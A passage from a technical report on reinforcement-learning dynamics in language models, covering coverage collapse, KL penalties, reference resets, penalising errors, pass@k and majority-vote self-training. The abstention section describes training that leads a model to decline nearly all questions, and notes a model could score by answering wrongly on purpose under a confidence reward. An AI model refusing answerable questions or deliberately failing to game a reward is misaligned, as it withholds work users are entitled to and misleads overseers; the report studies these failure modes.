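Suppose the average reward eventually comes within ε of the maximum and stays there. The theorem shows that the best response's probability must first have fallen to between e^(−L)/3 and 7e^(−L), where L = 1/(4√ε). Huang and colleagues call this fall coverage collapse, and the average reward rises throughout it. The run takes at least e^L/(630α√ε) steps, or at least 2e^(1/(16ε))/(315α) if there is no KL penalty.

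With ε = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.2, the minimum is about 4 × 10²⁵ steps without a penalty and about 680 with one. With the penalty, lowering ε to 0.0001 raises the minimum to 57 billion steps. By contrast, sampling from the starting model would produce the best response after six draws on average.

Exact gradients include every response, however rare, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the result. Its practical importance is harder to judge. The bounds are informative only for strict targets. At ε = 1/64, the best response could have a probability of up to 94 per cent at its supposed low point and still satisfy them. The loss in reward is also small, because a learner stuck on the second-best response at ε = 0.001 still gets a reward of 0.997.

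This kind of collapse also can't happen on a single question with pass-or-fail rewards. If every response earns 1 or 0, the average reward equals the probability of a correct response, so one can't fall while the other rises. The theorem applies to answers that earn partial credit, or to methods that succeed at different rates, like A and B at the start of the report.

### Why a fixed reference doesn't prevent it

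A KL penalty should in principle protect rare responses, but it pushes only weakly on a response that has become very rare. With weight β, the penalty adds β ln(π₀/π) to a response's effective reward, where π₀ is the response's probability under the reference policy and π is its current probability. This bonus grows without limit as the response gets rarer, but the gradient multiplies it by π. If a response's probability has fallen from 1/6 to one in a million, the bonus is about 12β and the resulting push is about 12β × 10⁻⁶.

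The penalty must also be weak, or the learner can't reach its target. In Huang and colleagues' example, the learner must give the best response at least two thirds of the probability to come within ε of the maximum. The odds of the best response against the second-best must therefore rise from 1:2 to at least 2:1, a fourfold change. With a penalty of weight β, the odds at the optimum change by a factor of e^(3ε/β), so β can be at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 2.2ε. At ε = 0.001, the maximum weight is about 0.002, which has little effect until the best response is already rare.

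In this example, a fixed reference prevents any response from being lost permanently. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any penalty weight above zero and up to 5, the policy converges to the penalised optimum, where every response has a positive probability. The policy still collapses temporarily before it converges, and the penalty doesn't keep the collapse short.

### Resetting the reference

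Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty and replace the reference with the latest model after each round of training. A round that reaches its optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This factor depends only on the reward, so a response gains no advantage from already being common.

With β = 1, one perfect round changes the probabilities of the best, second-best and worst responses in the earlier example from 16.7, 33.3 and 50 per cent to about 25, 47 and 28 per cent. The best response's odds relative to the second-best rise by 5 per cent each round, and after 28 rounds the best response has two thirds of the probability. With a fixed reference and the same penalty, the probabilities would stop changing after the first round.

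Real training only approximates each round's target, and errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its target, the shortfall in average reward after T rounds is at most β ln(2C)/T, where C measures how many draws the starting model needs to produce a best response. For C = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, this bound is 0.025. On at least 79 per cent of prompts, every model along the way produces best responses at least half as often as the starting model did.

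For a simplified version of PPO, another common training algorithm, the number of gradient steps then grows like 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. The full proof covers only models that adjust a layer of weights on top of fixed features. It also treats each response as a single unit, whereas a language model builds a response from many tokens.

In one demonstration, the best response started with a probability of 1/16, and the second-best, whose reward was now 0.8, started with a probability of 1/3. With a fixed reference, the average reward first reached 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Resetting the reference every 100 steps cut this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520. The advantage of resetting is much smaller here than in the theorem's extreme cases, but it is large enough to matter to a developer.

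Several training recipes, including DeepSeek-R1's, reset the reference from time to time. Huang and colleagues point out that trainers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round and either drop the penalty or treat it as they would a fixed one, but the theory requires a strong penalty and enough steps to come close to each round's target.

Resets work better when they start before a collapse than after it, because starting them afterwards makes the collapsed model the reference. With perfect rounds and β = 1, the best response would still rise from a probability of one in 180 million to match the second-best in about 380 rounds. But the guaranteed number of gradient steps is proportional to C, which would be 180 million instead of 6.

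### The squeezing effect

In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that training with verifiable rewards causes an "irreversible collapse" in which valid alternatives enter an absorbing state. Their argument concerns single tokens and has three steps.

Rewarding one token lowers the score of every other token, including valid ones. Penalising an error doesn't undo this, because the penalty raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so a rare valid token gains little. Once a valid token is so rare that a batch contains fewer than one copy of it on average, training no longer receives the signal that would raise its probability again.

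The second step is the squeezing effect, which Wang and colleagues take from Ren and Sutherland. Suppose a dominant token has a probability of 90 per cent, an error 9 per cent and a valid alternative 1 per cent. The model samples the error, and the trainer applies a penalty of size 1. The error's score falls by 0.91, the dominant token's rises by 0.90 and the alternative's rises by 0.01. When the scores are converted back to probabilities, the dominant token has 98 per cent and the alternative has 0.45 per cent, less than half its original probability even though its score rose.

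*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that such a penalty always raises the probability of the most likely token other than the penalised one. This squeezing is worse when the penalised token was already unlikely. If the trainer instead penalises the dominant token in this example, that token drops to 88 per cent and the alternative rises to about 1.1 per cent. Squeezing therefore does the most harm when the model's most likely token is right, or close to right, and errors are rare.

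*SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. The extension depends on how a gradient step changes the scores. If a trainer could lower one sequence's probability and rescale the rest, the probability of every other sequence would rise in the same proportion and none would be squeezed.

### Anchoring the policy to its reference

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called anchored policy optimisation. When the model makes an error, the trainer takes the reference policy's eight most likely tokens at that point, leaving out the error. The update then penalises the error and raises the total probability of the remaining tokens. When the model is right, the trainer lets it become more confident without pulling it towards the reference policy.

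They trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent. For pass@k, they drew 256 samples per problem on three of the benchmarks and 16 on the other two.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| | pass@k | 71.9 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
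| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 27.7 | 48.7 | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| | pass@k | 77.0 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@1 | 18.8 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| | pass@k | 55.1 | 43.8 | 47.0 | 47.1 |

The anchored method had the best average on both measures for all three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removing the anchor but keeping the slightly stronger penalty on errors lowered each measure by 1.8 points, so the anchor itself seems to help. The anchor is meant to repair the drop in pass@k under plain GRPO. That drop was about one point or less in the two Qwen models and 11.3 points in the Llama model, where the anchored method still lost 8.0 points.

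In Wang and colleagues' formula, the pull on an anchor token is its current probability times the total probability of tokens outside the anchor set. The pull therefore shrinks as the token becomes less likely, just as the ordinary gradient does. If the anchor set holds 90 per cent of the probability, a token with a probability of one in 100,000 gets a pull of one millionth, while a token at 80 per cent gets 0.08. The method can shift probability back towards the anchor set as a whole, but it does little for a single token that has nearly disappeared.

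### Is the state absorbing?

Wang and colleagues prove that the push on a valid token tends to zero as its probability does, and that a token with a probability of exactly zero would stay there. But a softmax with finite scores never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the proof doesn't establish an absorbing state. A token that averages less than one copy per batch can also still appear, and at an average of 0.1 copies it does so in about one batch in ten.

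Their experiments don't test irreversibility either. They trained each method from the original model and never tried to restore a collapsed one, so the anchored runs show only that less was lost. Pass@k can't show that a response has a probability of zero, since 256 samples will miss a response with a probability of one in a thousand 77 per cent of the time.

The practical part of their claim is much stronger. If a trainer draws eight responses each time a question comes up, a response with a probability of one in three million appears about once in 400,000 visits to that question, which is more than any ordinary training run makes. Exact gradients would give the response a tiny push at every step, and it would eventually return. When gradients are estimated from samples, the response almost never gets any direct reward, so the state in which it has been lost is nearly absorbing.

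### What sampling noise changes

When the model draws a rare response, the update is large. The response's score rises by the learning rate times its advantage (its reward minus the average) times 1 − π, where π is the response's probability, so the last factor is close to one. The exact gradient fades as the response becomes rarer because the model draws it less often. Sampling therefore replaces a steady, tiny push with long stretches of no reward and an occasional jump, while leaving the average update the same.

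Those long stretches could eliminate the response permanently if its probability kept shrinking fast enough, as it does under the reward-inaction rule. Softmax training slows the shrinking. When a dominant response with probability 1 − x earns a reward, its score rises only in proportion to x, so the other responses lose less each time. The same factor also makes a lost response slow to revive. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that action probabilities fall no faster than about 1/t after t steps. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the learner tries every action infinitely often.

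Suppose a learner has two actions, a dominant one that always earns a reward of 1 and another whose probability has fallen to 1 per cent. A reward-inaction learner with a step size of 0.5 has only about a 2 per cent chance of ever trying the rare action again. A softmax learner with a learning rate of 1 is certain to try it again eventually, and the expected number of tries reaches one after about 320 steps. If the rare action's probability starts at one in a million instead, reaching one expected try takes about 3.2 million steps.

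Mei and colleagues proved that the learner reaches the best action when the learning rate is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. Both results assume a separate score for each action and unlimited training time. They therefore contradict the claim that a lost response can never return, but offer little assurance that it will return within a fixed training budget.

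Some faster methods lack this protection. *Small steps no more* gives the examples of natural and normalised policy gradients for softmax policies, which rescale the update so that it doesn't shrink as the policy nears certainty. They reach the best action sooner with exact gradients, but with sampled actions and a constant learning rate they have a positive probability of choosing one inferior action forever.

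### What rounding changes

Limited numerical precision, which Shumailov and colleagues discuss, can also create a truly absorbing state, one that training cannot leave. This can happen when updates are too small to change a stored number. The fact that a computer has only finitely many states doesn't by itself make any of them absorbing.

Many trainers run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two or three significant digits. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a typical learning rate of one millionth. For a weight of median size, an update had to exceed about 61 millionths to change the BF16 value, but the update from a single step was about one millionth. After four steps, 98.84 per cent of the BF16 weights were the same as before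 training.

In this set-up small updates are delayed rather than lost, because the trainer also keeps a more precise copy of each weight, where they add up until the BF16 value changes. In the tests, BF16 models learned more slowly than models in FP16, a format with finer steps, but usually caught up on benchmark scores. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that without the precise copy, small updates are lost permanently. If every update is then too small to change a BF16 value, the weights stay fixed and the model is in a true absorbing state, whichever response it favours.

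Nazemi and colleagues removed the delay with stochastic rounding. If the precise weight has moved 1 per cent of the way to the next BF16 value, the trainer uses that value with a probability of 1 per cent. The BF16 weight therefore matches the precise one on average. With stochastic rounding, learning was as fast as in FP16.

Rounding can also affect the probabilities directly, because the common 32-bit format turns positive numbers far below 10⁻⁴⁵ into exactly zero. Sampling would never show the difference between zero and a probability that small.

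### What shared parameters change

The calculations so far give every response its own score. In a real network, training on one question changes the answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out Ren and Sutherland's formula for this. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probabilities on question x′ after training on question x is a product of four factors:

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

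Here η is the learning rate and G is the error signal from the question used in training. K measures how much the two questions depend on the same parameters, and A accounts for the softmax on x′. The fading factor, which is the probability of the lost response to x′, does not appear in K or G. Learning a method on one question can therefore make the model much more likely to use that method on another question where it had almost disappeared.

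Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Methods that gave more frequent rewards, encouraged variety or assigned credit more precisely all failed. Adding easier examples of the task to the training set let the model eventually solve the hard ones, with no change to the training algorithm. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar transfer on mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. The researchers rewrote the problems in easier formats and trained the model on its correct answers, and its accuracy then improved on the original problems too.

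Partial credit can have the same effect. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ordinary GRPO made no progress on programming tasks where no sampled program passed every test. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed, until the model very occasionally passed them all. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, and performance improved rapidly.

These experiments began with abilities that the models had rarely or never shown, so they are only indirect evidence about responses that training has suppressed. The abilities described as never shown may also have had a small probability, since a model with a 4.6 per cent chance of solving a problem still fails 64 times in a row about one time in twenty.

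Shared parameters can also make a rare response harder to recover. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on a mix of easy and hard problems became more confident on the easy ones and stopped learning on the hard ones. Larger batches and longer runs didn't restart progress on problems where the model's chance of success was close to zero.

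## Whether penalising errors keeps alternatives alive

In the squeezing example, penalising an error also made a rare valid alternative less likely. Several groups have tested whether penalties still preserve such alternatives over a whole training run. In their experiments, an outside checker marks every answer right or wrong, and the model learns only from the right answers, only from the wrong ones, or from both.

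### Why the two signals act differently

When answers are marked only right or wrong, raising the total probability of right answers is the same as lowering the total probability of wrong ones. The basic policy gradient would therefore be identical for right-only and wrong-only training if it were averaged over every response the model might give. The two differ mainly because real training uses a few samples at a time.

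Suppose a model uses a common correct method 50 per cent of the time, a rarer correct method 10 per cent and a wrong method 40 per cent. The trainer makes one update with a learning rate of 1.

| Update | Common correct method | Rarer correct method | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Reward the common method | 70% | 7.6% | 23% |
| Reward the rarer method | 37% | 30% | 33% |
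| Penalise the wrong method | 71% | 9.6% | 19% |

With rewards, the rarer method becomes much more likely when the model happens to sample it and less likely when the model samples the common one, so its survival depends on chance. Penalising the wrong method barely affects the rarer one.

Right-only and wrong-only training differ more once the wrong method has gone. Under right-only training, the shares of the correct methods keep drifting by chance, as in filtered self-training. Wrong-only training has no errors left to penalise, so it stops and the mix of correct methods stays the same.

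### The first comparison

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight attempts per problem. They tested it on separate MATH problems and on two American school competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Each table cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in per cent.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
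|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Wrong-only training raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering pass@256. It kept the model's entropy close to the untrained level, while right-only training reduced entropy quickly and GRPO fell in between. The MATH results are the strongest evidence, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and a gap of 6.6 points there is a difference of two problems. On MATH, the right-only model scored below the untrained model with as few as four samples per problem.

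A second test is more relevant to recovery. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering and solves 94.5 per cent of MATH problems at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Wrong-only training brought it to 94.0 per cent and GRPO to 93.9, but right-only training did not improve it. The model already had the ability, but rewarding correct answers in its current style didn't bring it out.

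When training only penalised wrong answers, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. Adding rewards for correct answers, at a tenth of the weight of the penalties, avoided this.

### When the alternatives are no better

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and concluded that training needs both correct and incorrect samples. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind alone helped, but less than training on both. At pass@32, training on incorrect samples alone matched but didn't beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both kinds. On a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, training on either kind alone made performance worse.

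The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in two ways. When trained only on right answers, it learned to guess without working through the problem. When it was trained only on wrong answers, the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones, until the model produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues also found that wrong-only training produced the most word sequences the model had not used before, which they count as discovery, but garbled text would also score well on that measure.

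In *Mirage or Method* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that such differences depend on how good the model already is at the subject. They trained two models for 300 steps with DAPO and with each of its two one-sided versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Untrained | Both | Wrong only | Right only |
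|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Where the model was already competent, either rewarding correct answers or penalising wrong ones was nearly enough on its own. On the puzzles, penalising wrong answers alone produced no improvement, although it kept entropy higher. If nearly all the model's alternative answers are also wrong, a penalty mostly replaces one error with another. High entropy is therefore poor evidence that useful alternatives have survived.

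The comparison is slightly biased against penalties because DAPO, like GRPO, learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, whereas Zhu and colleagues penalised those answers too.

### The case for leaving errors out

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, argue that explicit penalties are unnecessary, because penalising a few sampled errors covers very little of the huge range of possible ones. Their method, POPO, learns only from right answers, but they prove that wrong answers still receive an "implicit negative gradient". Apart from a small term from an entropy bonus, a wrong answer's score falls at a rate equal to its probability.

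The theorem is correct, but the implicit penalty also lowers the score of a correct response that the model didn't sample, at the same rate as a wrong response of equal probability. It therefore doesn't resolve the worry about training only on correct responses.

POPO had a higher average score than GRPO on all six models tested, for example 63.1 against 61.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These scores are all pass@8, and eight samples are too few to show whether rarer solutions survived. POPO also keeps the model close to a slowly updated copy of itself, which seems to matter more than leaving out the errors. On the two benchmarks Xu and Fang used to test the method's parts, a smaller model averaged 37.3 per cent with full POPO, 33.3 with GRPO and 30.9 with POPO without the slow updating.

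### Does a falling pass@k mean lost ability?

GRPO learns from errors too, yet it lowered pass@256 on MATH. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern much more widely. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

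Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The untrained and trained versions of the model each solved 25 of these problems. The untrained version gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them, and the trained version for 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it already had but adds no new ones, so the untrained model sets an upper limit on what the trained model can solve.

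Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the falling scores but dispute that conclusion. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it keeps concentrating the model's choices. In their run on MATH, increasing the passes through the data from 5 to 20 raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

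They also followed the problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Some of these changes must be noise, because 256 attempts can easily miss a rare solution.

In their other experiment, which doesn't have this weakness, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so every update was a penalty. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on two difficult benchmarks. When they updated only on problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and to fall further the higher the success rate.

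The method they built on this result gives most of its weight to unsolved problems. It kept pass@256 within half a point of the untrained model's, or slightly above it, on three benchmarks, and raised it by 10 points, or three problems, on AIME 2025. Stopping training after 5 passes also avoided much of the loss. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@256 was 78.5 per cent before training, 77.4 after 5 passes and 73.7 after 20.

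*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a fixed upper limit. It studies checkers that can show that an answer is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, about 21 per cent of the programs that passed the public tests were still wrong, and in another set, TACO, about 65 per cent were. Rewarding every program that passes would reinforce these faults. The paper's method, NOPO, therefore penalises programs that fail and doesn't reward those that pass. The penalty weakens once a failed program has become less likely than it was under the reference policy.

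| Qwen3-4B on CodeContests | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 47.7 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 64.1 | 67.0 |

Doubling the attempts from 256 to 512 raised the untrained model's score by less than a point, so it would need far more attempts to reach 67 per cent. Yue and colleagues were right that standard training often narrows what a model can reach, but the untrained model doesn't set the limit for every method. Training with penalties alone, as NOPO does, barely changed pass@1, much as the linear reward-penalty automaton kept trying every action without committing to the best one.

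### How a penalty can teach a model to say nothing

Penalties can also trap a model that has a safe way to avoid them. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a scoring rule meant to discourage models from making things up. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ, and declining to answer scores 0. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82 per cent for λ = 4.5.

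Suppose a model would be right 90 per cent of the time on half of its questions and 20 per cent on the other half. With λ = 4.5, answering earns 0.45 on average on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, so the model should answer the easy half and decline the rest.

Now suppose that a single score v controls how willing the model is to answer any question, so that it answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The average push on v is then

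p(1 − p) × (0.45 − 3.4)/2 = −1.475 p(1 − p).

The hard questions outweigh the easy ones, so the model learns to decline everything. If it began by answering 88 per cent of questions, its average reward rises from about −1.3 towards zero, which looks like steady improvement on a training chart.

A KL penalty ought to pull the model back towards its original willingness to answer, v₀. With weight β, the pull is

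β p(1 − p)(v₀ − v).

The pull contains the same factor, p(1 − p), as the push from the reward. When p is one in a thousand, both forces are close to zero, and with β = 0.01 the pull is still only about a seventeenth of the push. The two forces eventually balance, but in Che and colleagues' model, with the same β, they do so at an answer rate of around 10⁻¹³.

With a separate v for each question, the factor p(1 − p) would still slow learning but couldn't reverse its direction. On an easy question, the reward would always push towards answering. The balance would lie at v₀ + 0.45/β for an easy question and v₀ − 3.4/β for a hard one, so each question would end up on the correct side, apart from those very near the threshold. Real models fall between these extremes because they distinguish questions through shared parameters. In Che and colleagues' analysis, a model that reads its own confidence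 through a signal with a limited range can escape, but only after a very long time.

GRPO also distorts the penalty by rescaling rewards within each group. In a group with one answer and fifteen refusals, the answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The intended penalty of 4.5 then acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 82 to 50 per cent.

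Che and colleagues tested the collapse on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mix on which answering every question loses points. They tracked 500 of the questions that the model usually got right. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In control runs they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

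A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near one answer in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65. The collapsed state is therefore nearly absorbing, as the theory predicts. The smaller model did not recover in 8,000 steps.

Their fix removes refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for being right, plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The confidence score always rewards the model for correcting a wrong confidence report, and the model can't avoid this feedback by staying silent.

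The reward for being right is essential. Without it, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would average 0.79 by trying its best and reporting 0.3, but could score 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0. With a reward of 2 for a right answer, as in the experiments, trying its best averages 1.39, which is more than the 1 it would still get for failing on purpose.

With this training, the smaller model's coverage (here, the share of questions it would answer) rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. But the researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they haven't shown that the repair works when the model states its confidence in words. They also haven't tested the collapse with free-form refusals.

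### Which penalties bring alternatives back

The effect of a penalty depends on which answers gain the probability it removes. This may explain why two of the successful methods differ on problems where every attempt failed. Chen and colleagues gained from penalising these problems, while NOPO ignores them, and Xu and colleagues got worse results when they included them. Chen and colleagues trained on MATH, where the model was right in about two thirds of its attempts, so it probably had a good alternative available even on a problem it had just failed eight times. Xu and colleagues ran their test on TACO, where the untrained model solved only 14 per cent of problems within 16 attempts, so penalising errors mostly leads to other errors.

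Penalising sampled errors can restore an alternative only if the model still assigns it a reasonable probability. If refusals aren't penalised too, the model may stop giving wrong answers but get stuck refusing to answer.

A different kind of penalty acts directly on the loss of alternatives. The usual KL penalty fades as a response becomes rare, because it averages over the current model's responses. Che and colleagues point out that the reversed version, which averages over the reference policy's responses, doesn't fade. In the example with a single v, its pull towards answering is β(p₀ − p), where p₀ is the original 88 per cent. With β = 0.01, the model would still answer about 0.6 per cent of the time, or about once in every ten groups of sixteen attempts. Like the floor that Armstrong gave the automata, the penalty carries no information about which answers are right, but it keeps the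 model producing some answers for the checker to mark.

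## Whether a model that grades itself can leave a wrong answer

A model can also train without a checker. The trainer then bases the reward on the model's own answers, usually on how often they agree or how confident the model is in them. Neither measure depends on whether an answer is right, so a wrong answer can receive as much reward as a correct one.

### How a vote becomes a reward

In majority-vote training, each response that matches the model's most common answer earns 1, even if that answer has less than half the votes, and every other response earns 0. Suppose that three of eight samples give the same wrong answer, two give the correct answer, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The average reward is then 3/8. In the formula that Hwang and colleagues use, each answer's score changes by its share of the votes times its reward minus the average reward, with the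 subtraction done first. The table shows the results for a step size of 1, assuming that the starting probabilities match the vote shares.

| Answer | Votes | Reward minus average | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 3 | +0.625 | +0.234 | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Correct answer | 2 | −0.375 | −0.094 | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| Each other wrong answer | 1 | −0.375 | −0.047 | 12.5% | 11.3% |

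The correct answer's score falls further than any other losing answer's because it has more votes. With an outside checker, the same eight samples would have raised its score by 0.188.

The winner also becomes more likely to win the next vote. With two possible answers and ties broken at random, an answer that has a 60 per cent chance of being sampled wins an eight-sample vote 71 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 80 per cent, it wins 97 per cent of the time.

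### Rewards for confidence

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model gives to its own tokens. One of the simplest is the average log-probability of a response with T tokens:

r = (1/T) Σ ln π(yₜ),

where π(yₜ) is the probability that the model gave to token t. Suppose an answer is a single token, and the model gives 60 per cent to a wrong answer and 40 per cent to the correct one. They earn −0.51 and −0.92, and the average reward is −0.67. The wrong answer therefore counts for +0.16 whenever the model samples it, and the correct one for −0.24. Here the correct answer can't even win a vote by luck.

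Other versions reward low entropy at each token, a high probability for the whole response, or "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that these rewards fail in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short responses, since ten tokens with a probability of 90 per cent each have a joint probability of 35 per cent, and a hundred have 0.003 per cent. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but encourages repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

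Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly in that comparison. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that self-certainty training collapsed in every setting tested. The results may differ because the first study tuned each method separately, while the second mostly used its software's default settings.

A confidence reward can occasionally correct a mistake. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. Training changed the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks its most likely next token, from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in what it already preferred. In the two corrected cases, the sampled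 response with the highest reward was usually right, even though the greedy answer was initially wrong.

### A race between two close answers

A wrong answer that leads at the start of majority-vote training may still lose if another is close behind. Hwang and colleagues work out how likely this is. Let ζ be the natural logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's, and let η be the step size. If every answer has its own score and the steps are small, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

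P(Z > ζ/(σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ measures the noise that the votes add over the race. For two answers and groups of eight, with no rescaling of rewards, σ works out at about 0.49. The table gives the runner-up's chance of winning.

| Starting split | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 28% | 40% |
| 52–48 | 12% | 30% |
| 55–45 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 60–40 | Almost 0% | 0.5% |

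Larger steps help the runner-up because a few lucky votes move the probabilities further. This is useful if the runner-up is correct, but it helps a wrong runner-up against a correct leader just as much.

A reversal becomes very unlikely once one answer is much more probable than the other. If two answers have probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent, the less likely one wins an eight-sample vote about once in 5,000 votes. At a step size of 0.1, each win reduces the gap in log-probability by at most 0.05. The gap is 2.94, so the less likely answer would need at least 59 wins to catch up. About two thirds of the votes would be unanimous and change nothing.

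This helps explain why none of the 1,792 decided questions mentioned at the start of the report switched to a different answer in runs that continued for 300 steps. If the questions were independent, that result would put the rate of reversals below about 0.2 per cent. But questions in the same set shared a model's parameters, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### When answers and questions share parameters

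In a real network, changing one answer's score also changes the others. As the lower-ranked answers lose probability, they can lower one of the top two answers more than the other, so the second-ranked answer may be more likely to win from the start. A version of the formula that ignored this effect fitted the results only if Hwang and colleagues assumed steps 12 to 40 times their real size.

They therefore measured how each answer's score would affect the others, simulated the race between answers, and finalized their forecasts before training began. They tested the forecasts on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. The forecasts were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards.

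Training on many questions together made the initially leading answer more likely to be overtaken. It won 68 per cent of the time in sets of 64 questions, compared with 83 per cent when each question had its own training run. The change is a correction only if the leading answer was wrong and the one that overtook it was right. For the smaller of the two Qwen models, the leading answer was wrong and the second-ranked answer right on 113 of the 500 questions.

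The answers in these experiments were single letters, and the training used no KL penalty or added exploration. The formula may not hold for long solutions, where many different responses can lead to the same answer.

### How correct answers disappear

Lin and colleagues followed majority-vote training on mathematics problems with full written solutions. The model produced 64 responses to each problem for the vote. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, ended up getting wrong, the correct answer had won about 58 per cent of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training.

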